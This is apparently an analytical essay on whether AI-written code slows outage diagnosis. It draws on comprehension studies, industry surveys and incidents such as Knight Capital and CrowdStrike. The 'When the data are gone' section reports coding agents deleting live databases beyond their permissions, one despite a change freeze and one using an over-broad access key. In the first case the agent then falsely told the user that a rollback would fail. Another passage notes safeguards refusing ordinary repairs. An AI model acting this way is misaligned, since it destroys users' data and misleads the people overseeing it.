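Using models from different companies would presumably help, but they can make the same mistakes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers rebuilt reported incidents in which coding agents had done harm. In one, a program's tests used the live database, and agents working on the program wiped its data. Across the rebuilt incidents, five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the researchers removed the supposed cause,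 for example by giving the tests a temporary database, the models made the mistake in at most 1% of sessions. Running tests is a normal part of any repair, so an agent fixing one failure could cause another in this way, and a second agent from a different company might well approve running the tests.

A compiler or an existing test suite is a more independent check on a model's code than another model is. Rust's compiler found about 16,000 errors in the new Bun, and the test suite, which was written before the translation, caught many more mistakes. Neither relied on Claude's judgement. A company loses much of this protection if the same agent writes both the program and its tests, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

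### When the repairer is unavailable

Engineers can use an AI agent to repair code only if they have access to it, and they can lose access to leading models at short notice. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely recalls that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, US export controls had made Fable, the model used for the rewrite, unavailable. A company in the middle of a repair with Fable would have had to switch to another model.

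If a government or an AI company suspends a leading model, every firm that relies on it to repair code loses it on the same day, whereas an engineer's illness affects only one company. A suspension might even come during a crisis, if officials suspect that AI caused it. This is speculation, but a company that plans for disasters should probably consider it.

Even when a model is available, it may refuse to help. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the safeguards that AI companies build in against hacking sometimes blocked ordinary repairs. Asking again usually worked, but when three retries didn't, the researchers counted the task as a failure. For an engineer whose service is down, even one refusal may cause a harmful delay. Lyu's interviewees also described tools that became better or worse overnight because the supplier had changed the model. An agent that passed a company's recovery exercise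 may therefore behave differently a few months later.

Finally, the agent may depend on the system that has failed. Engineers who reach it through a cloud service or a sign-in system can't use it when that service or system is down. The developers of such services have the most reason to worry, since failures in these services are the most likely to spread.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping accounts with two suppliers and practising with both, or by running a model on their own machines. In the comparison by Bi and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public, found the cause in 85.6% of cases when it worked through Codex. That is almost as good as Sol, so a backup need not be much worse at diagnosis. The backup does need hardware, access to the records and someone who has checked that it works, and it has to run outside the system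 it is meant to repair.

### What a person must understand to approve a fix

At Meta, Diviner can investigate incidents but can't change anything, and engineers decide how to respond to each one. This keeps an engineer responsible, but it protects users only if the engineer can tell a good fix from a bad one.

Some steps require little understanding. If an agent suggests turning off a feature for an hour, the engineer only needs to know that she can turn it back on and that users can do without it. A diagnosis is often easy to check too. For the shop's failure, she could confirm without reading any code that the refused connections began and inventory's traffic stopped when the trouble started. She would then know where to look, though not why inventory was unreachable.

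A change to the code is harder to judge. Lyu's interviewees said agents now produce changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines, and one admitted "there is really no way to read it". An emergency fix may be much shorter, but its effects can reach beyond the lines that changed. The engineer could test the fix on a copy of the system with realistic traffic, as Fu and colleagues did, instead of reading the code. At the appointment company, she could make the text messages fail, cancel sixty appointments and see whether patients can still book.

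This test would still pass if the agent had broken the clinics' rule by sending the text message last, since that rule appears in neither the code nor the test. One of Lyu's interviewees, complaining about unwritten knowledge in general, said that a developer can ask a colleague why the code is as it is, but "the model has no way to ask". Engineers can set up an agent to stop and ask a person such questions, but the agent still has to notice that something is missing, and someone has to know the answer.

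Sumner approved a change that added about a million lines without reading them all. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, read much of the code next to the original and waited for every test to pass. He also knew the original program extremely well, having written its first version. So a person can approve AI-written code without understanding each line, but the Bun case provides no evidence that someone who doesn't understand the system can do so safely.

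## How much longer people take to find faults in code that an AI wrote

Some people expect repairs to come too late, while others see AI-written code as ordinary inherited code. They disagree mainly about t(diagnose), the time it takes to find the fault. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how AI affects this time. Most of their experiments use short programs and few participants, and none involves a real outage, but they give some idea of where the extra time would come from.

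### Authors, prompters and strangers

Oertel and colleagues published the most direct comparison in November 2026. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. The study used three small programming tasks in Java: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each task required one method, a short block of code that does one job. Each participant wrote one method by hand and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers rotated the tasks so that an easy one couldn't favour either way of working. Both written methods had to pass the researchers' tests.

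The researchers then planted errors, for example by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. Each participant searched for four errors in the hand-written method, four in the generated one and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They could use only reading to find the errors. Nobody had told them about this test beforehand, since they might then have studied the code more closely than usual.

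| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times per error are estimates that allow for differences between tasks and between participants.

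Participants searched code they had written themselves about 20% faster than code they had generated with AI, and found 11% more of the errors. They spent an estimated 21.7% less time per error in their own code, but the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 1% to 38%.

The result is clearer for unseen code, where participants took more than twice as long per error as in generated code, so people do learn something about code by generating it. They have to write a prompt, judge the answer and fit it into the program. Some of the benefit may come just from working on the problem, because participants had read only a description for the unseen code.

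Participants took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in their own. This ratio matters most if an agent writes code that nobody reads, since the code is then new to everyone at the company. But it doesn't show that AI-written code is unusually hard to follow, because participants might have taken just as long with a method written by another person. One participant found the unseen code easier than the generated code and took this as a sign that human-written code is easier to understand, but an AI had written both.

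Participants took about 25 minutes to write a method by hand and 15 with the AI, so they saved ten minutes and later lost half a minute in the search for errors. Oertel and colleagues describe this loss as small and quickly recovered. In an outage, however, time saved months earlier does not help, and any extra time spent searching uses up T. Participants also missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and an engineer who overlooks the fault may spend a long time looking elsewhere.

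Memory seems to explain much of people's advantage in finding errors in code they wrote themselves. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. But they had produced both in the same session, and the survey by Krüger and colleagues suggests that such familiarity fades within months. If a defect stays hidden that long, the person who wrote the code may not find it much faster than someone who had the code generated.

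The experiment may also understate the difference, because the AI was weak by current standards. It was a version of Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for the researchers to run themselves, with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the task description for the grade task, its first answer was wrong all ten times. Participants therefore had to read and correct its code. Someone whose agent produces working code on the first try has less reason to read it. Oertel and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that a better model might write code that is easier to understand because it is closer to what the developer expects.

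How people used the chat also seems to matter. Those who kept more of the AI's lines took longer to find each error, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both were slower still. This fits what participants said in interviews, where ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one said, "That's a problem for my future self." But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

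People were fairly good at judging what they understood. Before the search, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the two methods equally, 12 rated it higher for their own code and three rated it higher for the generated code. Higher ratings went with faster searches, which gives some support to the surveys in which engineers rated their own understanding of AI-written code. But judging one's understanding of a single method is much easier than judging one's understanding of a whole system.

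### What people learn while an AI writes the code

An engineer's speed in an outage also depends on whether she knows the tools the program relies on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning such tools. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program handle several tasks at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, including a timer that keeps counting while other functions run, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

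The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the developers without AI learned to debug by getting stuck. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of those errors requires understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin hadn't originally planned to break down the scores by question type, so that result needs confirmation. Five of Oertel's participants similarly said they had learned where to look for the planted errors from their own mistakes while programming.

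Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. At every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average. This fits Ginac's claim that long general experience doesn't protect someone who is new to a particular piece of software.

The researchers watched recordings of how the AI group worked and found six patterns.

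| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left all the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
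| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

People who used the AI to understand what they were doing learned roughly as much as the average developer without AI, or more. Those who asked it only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything. Retyping the AI's code was no better for learning than pasting it, so thinking about the code seems to be what helps people learn.

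However, the groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Developers also chose how they worked, and someone who asks good questions might have learned Trio well anyway. Anthropic does not claim that the pattern of use caused the scores.

The lowest scores are the most worrying for repairs. The four developers who kept returning to the AI with errors learned the least and also took the longest. Ginac's engineer, who accepts one plausible patch after another, works the same way. She loses only time if the AI eventually finds the fault, but if it doesn't, she has learned little that would help her continue alone.

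Shen and Tamkin's experiment can't show how much longer a diagnosis would take, because it quizzed people on a library straight after an hour's work and didn't time them searching for a fault. It does suggest how AI could slow diagnosis in many programs at once. An engineer who never learned how database connections work would struggle at the appointment company and with any other system that could run out of connections. Shen and Tamkin think coding agents would reduce learning further, because agents need even less participation than a chat. Both worked on the study through Anthropic, which sells such agents, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain an unfavourable result.

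### When everyone is new to the code

These two experiments tested what people knew after making something with AI. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone else takes over the code. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 participants across both stages, 95% were professionals.

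The median time for the second stage was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI, but times varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also found no reliable difference in the quality of the finished code, except perhaps a slight improvement when the first developer habitually used AI.

This can be true even if Oertel's results are right. AI could slow repairs by producing code that is harder for everyone to read. It could also leave a company with nobody who knows the code, even if the code is no worse. Borg and colleagues tested only the first possibility, because everyone in their second stage was new to the code. Oertel and colleagues came closer to testing the second by comparing what the same people knew about code they had written and code they had generated.

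Suppose a programmer at the appointment company had written the cancellation code by hand. If she had left last year, the engineer on duty would be unfamiliar with the code either way, so the company is probably not much worse off for having used an agent. If she were the one on duty that Monday, she could draw on her memory of writing the code, which the company loses by using an agent. So the experiments give some support to the view that AI-written code is like other inherited code, but mainly for code whose author would have left or forgotten it anyway.

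Even this support is limited. The data in *Echoes of AI* are consistent with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more to extend, and the paper calls its trial underpowered. Only a third of the people assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution. Many worked with interruptions, so their times are partly their own estimates. They were also extending a working program rather than finding out why one had failed. Borg, who co-wrote the paper, works at CodeScene, whose measure of code quality the study used.

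The AI assistants are also out of date. The developers worked in late 2024, mostly with tools that completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. None handed the whole task to an agent, so they steered the AI more closely than they would a coding agent. Four of the developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, an early sign of how much code agents can produce, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues suspected that these larger versions took longer to learn, but found no clear pattern in their data.

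The paper also speculates that AI-assisted code might be easy to take over because AI models favour standard solutions, which contain fewer surprises for the next reader, but the study didn't measure this. It did not find that AI made the code worse, but the paper warns that developers may end up with only a shallow understanding of it.

### Working code that its makers don't understand

Several smaller studies suggest that people can finish a programming task with AI without understanding the result. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao and colleagues had 15 participants make changes to an existing program. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, they worked faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable gain in understanding. Participants who repeatedly inspected and revised the code understood the program better. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed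 a moderate gain or loss in understanding from using Copilot.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), which examines how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, describes an earlier study with a similar result. In that study, people with only a medium understanding of a system completed a task with AI that comparable people without AI did not. This helps a company that wants a new feature, but it also means that a finished feature is weak evidence of whether the person who made it could repair it.

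Averages can hide large differences between people. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, who tested 21 programmers and found no major difference in understanding between work with and without AI. The researchers also grouped novices by how they relied on AI. The "AI-steered" novices performed well only with AI, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had done to a new task. If one of them is on duty when the AI is unavailable, they may struggle to repair a failure that the average programmer could handle.

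The experiments with chats may understate what happens with agents. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) questioned students who had built websites with agents or chatbots, and had them extend their own code without an agent. Extending code is closer to maintenance than answering a quiz is. Agents helped the students build the websites but left them poorly prepared to extend the code. Students who pasted in copied prompts or automatically accepted the agent's edits understood less. Participants knew that they understood less with agents, but preferred them because they were quick and easy to use. These results can't simply be added to Oertel's to estimate how an engineer with an agent would do.

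AI also affects how people read code, which matters if an engineer asks it for an explanation during an outage. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines and let them use Google's Gemini with three of the pieces. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated and the student pressed a button. Researchers who study driving use this test because people respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention.

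The students responded 11.2% more slowly when Gemini was available, although they didn't rate the work as harder. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed each piece of code, when they could no longer use Gemini. Average quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on about half the quizzes, so a harder quiz might have shown a difference in either direction.

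An 11% slower reaction time doesn't mean that a diagnosis takes 11% longer. But an engineer who spends hours comparing an AI's explanations with the code may tire sooner than she realises. About a quarter of the students mostly read the explanations instead of the code, and one said this had made them miss vital information. Gemini did not write the code, so these results are about using AI to read unfamiliar code, whoever wrote it.

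### What engineering leaders report

Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists largely of surveys. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. All of the companies develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, which are much closer to the systems at issue than a student's website is. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 35% of their AI-generated code reaches production before the engineering teams fully understand it. Their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In the six months before the survey, 81% of the leaders' organisations had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools.

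The hours alone don't show that debugging has become slower. If an engineer used to spend 17 hours writing code and 17 debugging, and AI now writes much of the code, she may spend 10 hours producing code and still 17 debugging. Debugging would then take up a larger share of her programming time without having slowed. To show that it had slowed, Undo would need to compare the time spent per fault before and after the company adopted AI. Stokel-Walker attributes the long hours largely to code that teams don't yet understand, but the figures don't establish that link.

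The 35% is also hard to interpret. Leaders were describing other people's understanding, and "fully" is a high standard that much human-written code would fail too. An incident linked to AI tools may not have been caused by AI-written code, as the dispute over Amazon's outages shows. The count also doesn't measure how long anyone took to find the cause.

Undo has an interest in persuading managers that debugging is a growing problem. It may still be right, as 79% of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. One possible reason is that the time saved in writing code goes into checking and fixing it. Undo recommends that companies track defect rates and the average time to resolve a problem, instead of counting lines of code. Comparing resolution times for faulty code written by people and by AI would provide much better evidence than the leaders' impressions.

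### From one method to a failing system

If Oertel's ratios applied directly to the inequality, a failure that the code's author could diagnose in 30 minutes would take about 38 minutes for someone who had generated the code and about 80 for a stranger. With an hour available for diagnosis, only the stranger would be too late.

An outage differs from the experiment in ways that could make these ratios either too high or too low. Oertel's participants were given the faulty method and a description of what it should do, and they knew the method contained errors. An engineer in an outage starts from a symptom and has to find out which part of the system to read. Much of this work is checking measurements and logs, which may take about the same time regardless of who wrote the code. If these checks take 20 of the author's 30 minutes, the stranger is slower only in the other ten and finishes in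 about 47 minutes, well within the hour.

False alarms could have the opposite effect. In code they hadn't seen before, about one in eight of the lines that participants marked as errors contained no error, compared with about one in forty in their own code. Wrong marks had no consequences for participants, but an engineer who acts on a false alarm during an outage has to start the diagnosis again. An engineer who doesn't know a large system may also have to learn how several components affect one another before suspecting any single method.

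We therefore can't estimate the hours an outage takes to repair by multiplying the minutes measured in comprehension experiments. In Microsoft's November outage, scattered production data seem to have delayed diagnosis more than difficult code did, and the experiments included nothing comparable. Their participants also worked alone, with no users waiting and no risk of making the damage worse.

In most of the tests, people also had to show their understanding without AI. That is a sensible way to measure what they know, but engineers in a real outage will use an agent if they can. The results therefore apply best when the agent is unavailable, refuses to help or has given a wrong answer. These cases may be uncommon, but they are the ones in which people have to do the repair themselves.

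### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared how long people take to diagnose the same realistic failure in a system that agents wrote and in one written by hand. To do so, researchers would need one team to write a system with many components by hand, and another to direct agents to write a version that behaves the same way. After several months, long enough for people to forget details, the researchers would trigger the same latent defect in both versions under realistic traffic and time each team from the first alert to a correct diagnosis. They would also give each version to people who had never worked on it.

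If the team that wrote its version by hand is faster than the team that directed agents, the difference is the extra time people need when they haven't written the code themselves. Comparing the two groups of strangers would show whether AI-written code is harder to read, which *Echoes of AI* left open. If the team that directed agents does no better than strangers to the same version, people learn little that lasts from supervising an agent.

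All the groups should have normal logs and monitoring, and the researchers should repeat the test with and without help from an AI agent. They should record wrong fixes as well as times, and report the slowest diagnoses, because even if the average is 40 minutes, one failure in twenty could take a day.

Such an experiment would be expensive. *Echoes of AI* had 75 people in its second stage and couldn't establish whether a difference of 37 minutes was real, and diagnosis times in a large system would probably vary even more. Testing each person on several failures would help, because researchers could then compare people with themselves, as Oertel and colleagues did. Fu and colleagues already plant faults in live copies of applications to test agents. Researchers could test people the same way, but they would still need matching versions of the applications written by agents and by hand.

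It might also be hard to keep the control group from using AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Checking recordings is practical for an hour's work, but much less so for a team that builds a system by hand over several months. The agents may also have changed by the time the results appear, as the tools in *Echoes of AI* did.

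Companies could get weaker evidence sooner from their own incidents. Many probably record when an alert arrived and when engineers found the cause. They could add whether an agent wrote the faulty code and whether anyone on duty had worked on it before. Records from enough companies would also allow a first test of Ginac's prediction about organisations that rely heavily on AI. But companies don't give agents and people the same work. If agents mostly write the simpler parts, engineers may find faults there quickly just because the code is simpler.

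## How long a failure can last before the damage spreads or becomes permanent

Slower diagnosis can make a repair too late, depending on the time available, T, which ranges from minutes in share trading to days in some other services. Financial regulators set limits in their rules, while people in other industries have mostly learned from accidents how long they can wait.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

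Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges made more than 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

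Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones. It had an old feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were complete.

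Staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, so they looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, in effect a rollback, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Rollback normally helps because the earlier version worked, but at Knight the earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the losses without any diagnosis. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technical staff clear guidance on when to do this. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight had so little time that a limit that stopped trading automatically would have helped more than a highly skilled engineer.

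People wrote all of this code, and the defect stayed hidden for seven years. Coding agents might make leftover code like this more common, since some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed complained that agents leave old versions in place. The rule that Knight broke, which dates from 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, regardless of who or what wrote the software.

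### Two hours for clearing and settlement

After a trade, payment systems, clearing houses and share registries have to move the money and the shares. Regulators call these institutions "financial market infrastructures". They must settle obligations by the end of the day, because a bank that doesn't receive a payment may be unable to make its own. Under international guidance from 2016, they should therefore be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours, even in extreme scenarios, according to the National Law Review.

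The guidance comes from CPMI-IOSCO, two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, and it also tells institutions to use judgement about when to resume. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a set of voluntary tools, warns that an institution that is running again two hours after an attack may have returned to the same vulnerable state. An institution that resumes after a failure caused by a latent defect may also have done so.

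One remedy in the toolkit is a second site that does the core work with different technology, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. If the appointment company had had such a site, with different cancellation code, patients could have kept booking there. But CPMI-IOSCO warns that a second design costs more, may not do everything the main site does, and adds complexity that can cause failures. According to the toolkit, an institution that can't recover during the day may also be able to lengthen T by staying open later, so that payments still settle before the day ends.

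In 2022, a CPMI-IOSCO assessment found that a small number of institutions had plans that weren't designed to meet the two-hour aim, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*.

EU law requires central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and the seller and guarantee the trade, to plan for recovering their critical functions within two hours. The requirement comes from technical standards that the European Union (2024) adopted under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms prepare for technical failures.

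DORA also requires financial firms to test their recovery procedures periodically. If they restore backups on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the originals (text in Advisera's *Article 12*). After an incident, firms must check that the recovered data are correct and consistent, according to Cyberday's *Article 12*. These rules apply whether or not AI wrote the code, and they protect more against lost data than against slow diagnosis.

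### Limits that firms set for themselves

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, requires each firm to list its important services and set a limit on how much disruption to each it can tolerate. The PRA's *Operational resilience* calls this limit an "impact tolerance". The firm has to set it at the point where further disruption would threaten the firm's soundness, its policyholders if it is an insurer, or, for the most important firms, the UK's financial stability. This limit is very close to T.

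The limit must include a length of time. The PRA gives 24 hours and the end of the day as examples, and imagines a service whose loss would threaten financial stability after five days. A firm can choose a shorter or longer limit if it can justify the choice. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits, according to UK Finance's *Navigating the road to operational resilience*.

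The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause of a disruption when they set the limit. AI-written code therefore gets no separate limit, which seems right, since a customer who can't pay her rent is no better off if a person wrote the faulty code. But the cause does affect whether a firm can recover in time. Firms must be able to stay within their limits in "severe but plausible scenarios", and a bank that relies on coding agents could test one in which nobody on duty has read the failing code. The PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason a firm can't yet stay within a limit, and a bank might try to use its reliance on coding agents as an excuse on those grounds.

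When these authorities discuss AI, they seem to be thinking mainly of attackers. The introduction to the CPMI-IOSCO toolkit describes AI systems that find weaknesses in hours, and defences that also use AI. The joint statement on AI-enabled attacks that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued in May 2026 refers firms to existing guidance on recovery. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, comes closer to the problem of maintenance. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, its paper, considers professional developers who have AI write most of their code but can still review it. The paper says it "remains to be seen" how fully they will review it as workloads grow and deadlines shorten.

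A hospital can't easily choose one limit, because it can often continue on paper. Nurses fill in printed forms, someone carries test results to the ward, and staff type everything into the computer later. Ireland's health service worked this way for weeks after a ransomware attack in May 2021, and took about four months to restore nearly all its systems. But paper is slower and makes mistakes more likely, so T may be months for an address change and minutes for an urgent blood test.

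### When the data are gone

A late repair is usually still worth having. But if a company loses its data and every backup, understanding the code won't recover records such as last week's bookings. Coding agents have come close to causing such a loss at least twice.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software with an AI agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes to the project, according to Fortune (2025). It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive said the company had backups and users could restore a whole project with one click. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

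In the second case, in April 2026, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in about nine seconds. A coding agent from the firm Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The backups seemed to be gone too, along with three months of reservations.

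Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer that opened the whole account, although Railway offers keys limited to a single project. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume at once. The same command made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data.

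PocketOS's founder described about 30 hours of disruption, but Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive and the founder were in touch. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from finding someone who knew the data still existed and could restore it. Railway has since made deletions through the older route reversible for 48 hours too.

In both cases, the agent did the damage by running a command, so these weren't failures of AI-written code. But an agent could write a clean-up program that deletes too much the first time it runs.

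Slow corruption may be a greater danger than sudden deletion, because people notice a missing database at once. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and a defect has been altering customer records for 45 days, every backup contains some wrong records. Comprehension debt could make this more likely, since an engineer has to know what a correct record looks like to notice a wrong one. There are no figures yet on whether AI-written code corrupts data more often than other code.

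### When the repair tools fail too

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook's engineers later explained that a command given during routine maintenance had cut the connections between the company's data centres. A checking program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as they were set to do whenever they lost contact with the data centres.

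Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely, and many of their tools for investigating the failure had stopped working too. The company sent people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down. Once they had reconnected the network, they restored services gradually, because the sudden return of billions of users might have caused new failures. Much of the six hours therefore went into getting access, and engineers would still have had to travel to the data centres even if they had understood every line of the faulty program.

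AI-written code could make such traps more common if agents add dependencies that nobody notices. In a hypothetical case, an agent at the appointment company moves the engineers' emergency login onto the bookings database to remove some duplicate code. Everyone can log in as usual until the fifty connections fill up, and then the engineer is locked out of the tools she needs to free them. A company can look for such traps without understanding much code by disconnecting the main system in an exercise and seeing which tools still work. If its engineers rely on an agent for repairs, they should check that they can still reach it too.

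### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some failures continue after the original problem has gone. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Half its servers fail for five minutes, which cuts its capacity to 500. Users whose requests fail try again, and soon the service receives 1,600 requests a second. When the failed servers come back, the service can again answer 1,000, but most requests wait so long that users give up and send them again, which keeps the number at 1,600.

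Researchers call this a metastable failure. Engineers can end it by turning users away, but not by repairing the servers. If the company lets in only 500 requests a second, the service can answer all of them, the retries stop, and engineers can slowly let in more. Microsoft's email servers had a similar problem in November, when they stayed overloaded after Teams had moved elsewhere.

Engineers can limit the traffic entering a service without diagnosing the fault, but only if someone has already built the controls to do it. The engineers also have to recognise the pattern, because the natural response to overload is to add a few servers, and that may do little here.

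AI-written retry code could plausibly make a failure worse. A careful programmer makes a program wait longer after each failed attempt and eventually give up. A program that retries immediately and forever passes the same tests if the service it calls is always available during testing. It is an open question whether agents write careless retries more often than people do, and they may well write good ones if asked.

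### The same fault in many organisations

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an updated data file to Windows computers running its security software in organisations all over the world. The file required the software to read 21 values where only 20 existed, and computers that received it crashed. Many crashed again whenever someone restarted them. The mismatch had been in the software for months, but no earlier file had triggered it. Anderson and colleagues blame technical debt, while CrowdStrike, in its own analysis, identified more specific failures, including inadequate tests and the lack of a staged release for such files.

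CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to identify and withdraw the faulty update file. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers by then. Most of them couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 97% of its Windows installations were back online six days after the update.

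AI could also spread a fault to many organisations because a few models now write code for a great many companies. If one of these models tends to make the mistake that froze the appointment website, hundreds of unrelated companies may have the same hidden defect. Their systems would usually freeze at different times, because their text messages would fail on different days. But if they all used the same text-message provider, a single failure there would freeze them all at once.

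When researchers rebuilt incidents in which AI agents had done harm, models from different companies made the same mistakes. But the researchers had picked situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the result doesn't show how many running programs share a fault. Hand-written programs can share faults too, because people copy code from the same tutorials and build on the same libraries. To find out whether AI makes shared faults more common, researchers would have to compare how often the same fault appears in the AI-written and hand-written code of unrelated companies.

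Similar faults could be harder to deal with than CrowdStrike's in one respect. CrowdStrike could withdraw one file for everybody, but if an agent had written a separate version of the cancellation code for each of 200 companies, each would have to find its own mistake, perhaps under a different name and in a different place. The first company to find the cause could warn the others, who could then ask an agent to look for the same pattern. That would make diagnosis much faster, but only if the companies realised in time that they had the same problem.

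### More failures than experts

Suppose a widely used library contributes to the failure of those 200 companies, only 20 available engineers know the library well, and each repair takes one of them three hours. The engineers can help 20 companies at a time, so the last group gets its service back after 30 hours. If every company had a T of ten hours, the engineers would finish only the first 60 repairs in time, and the other 140 would come too late.

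In 2020, several American states needed people who knew COBOL in the same few weeks. The repair that CrowdStrike's customers needed took little skill, but they were short of people to do it because millions of computers needed it at once.

A single company can also run short of experts if failures become more frequent. On average,

failures open at once = failures per day × days each failure lasts

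If AI-written code doubled the number of failures and made each last a quarter longer, the company would have 2.5 times as many unresolved failures at once. The same few engineers may then have to choose which ones to leave unrepaired while they work on the others.

Some figures suggest that failures are becoming more frequent. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a Faros AI study of about 22,000 developers, which found that incidents per code change rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. It also cites CodeRabbit, which found an average of 10.83 problems in AI-generated changes and 6.45 in human ones. Both firms sell products to software teams, and CodeRabbit's product reviews AI-written code. The figures also don't show how serious the incidents were, and a team with more than three times as many small incidents isn't necessarily closer to a disaster.

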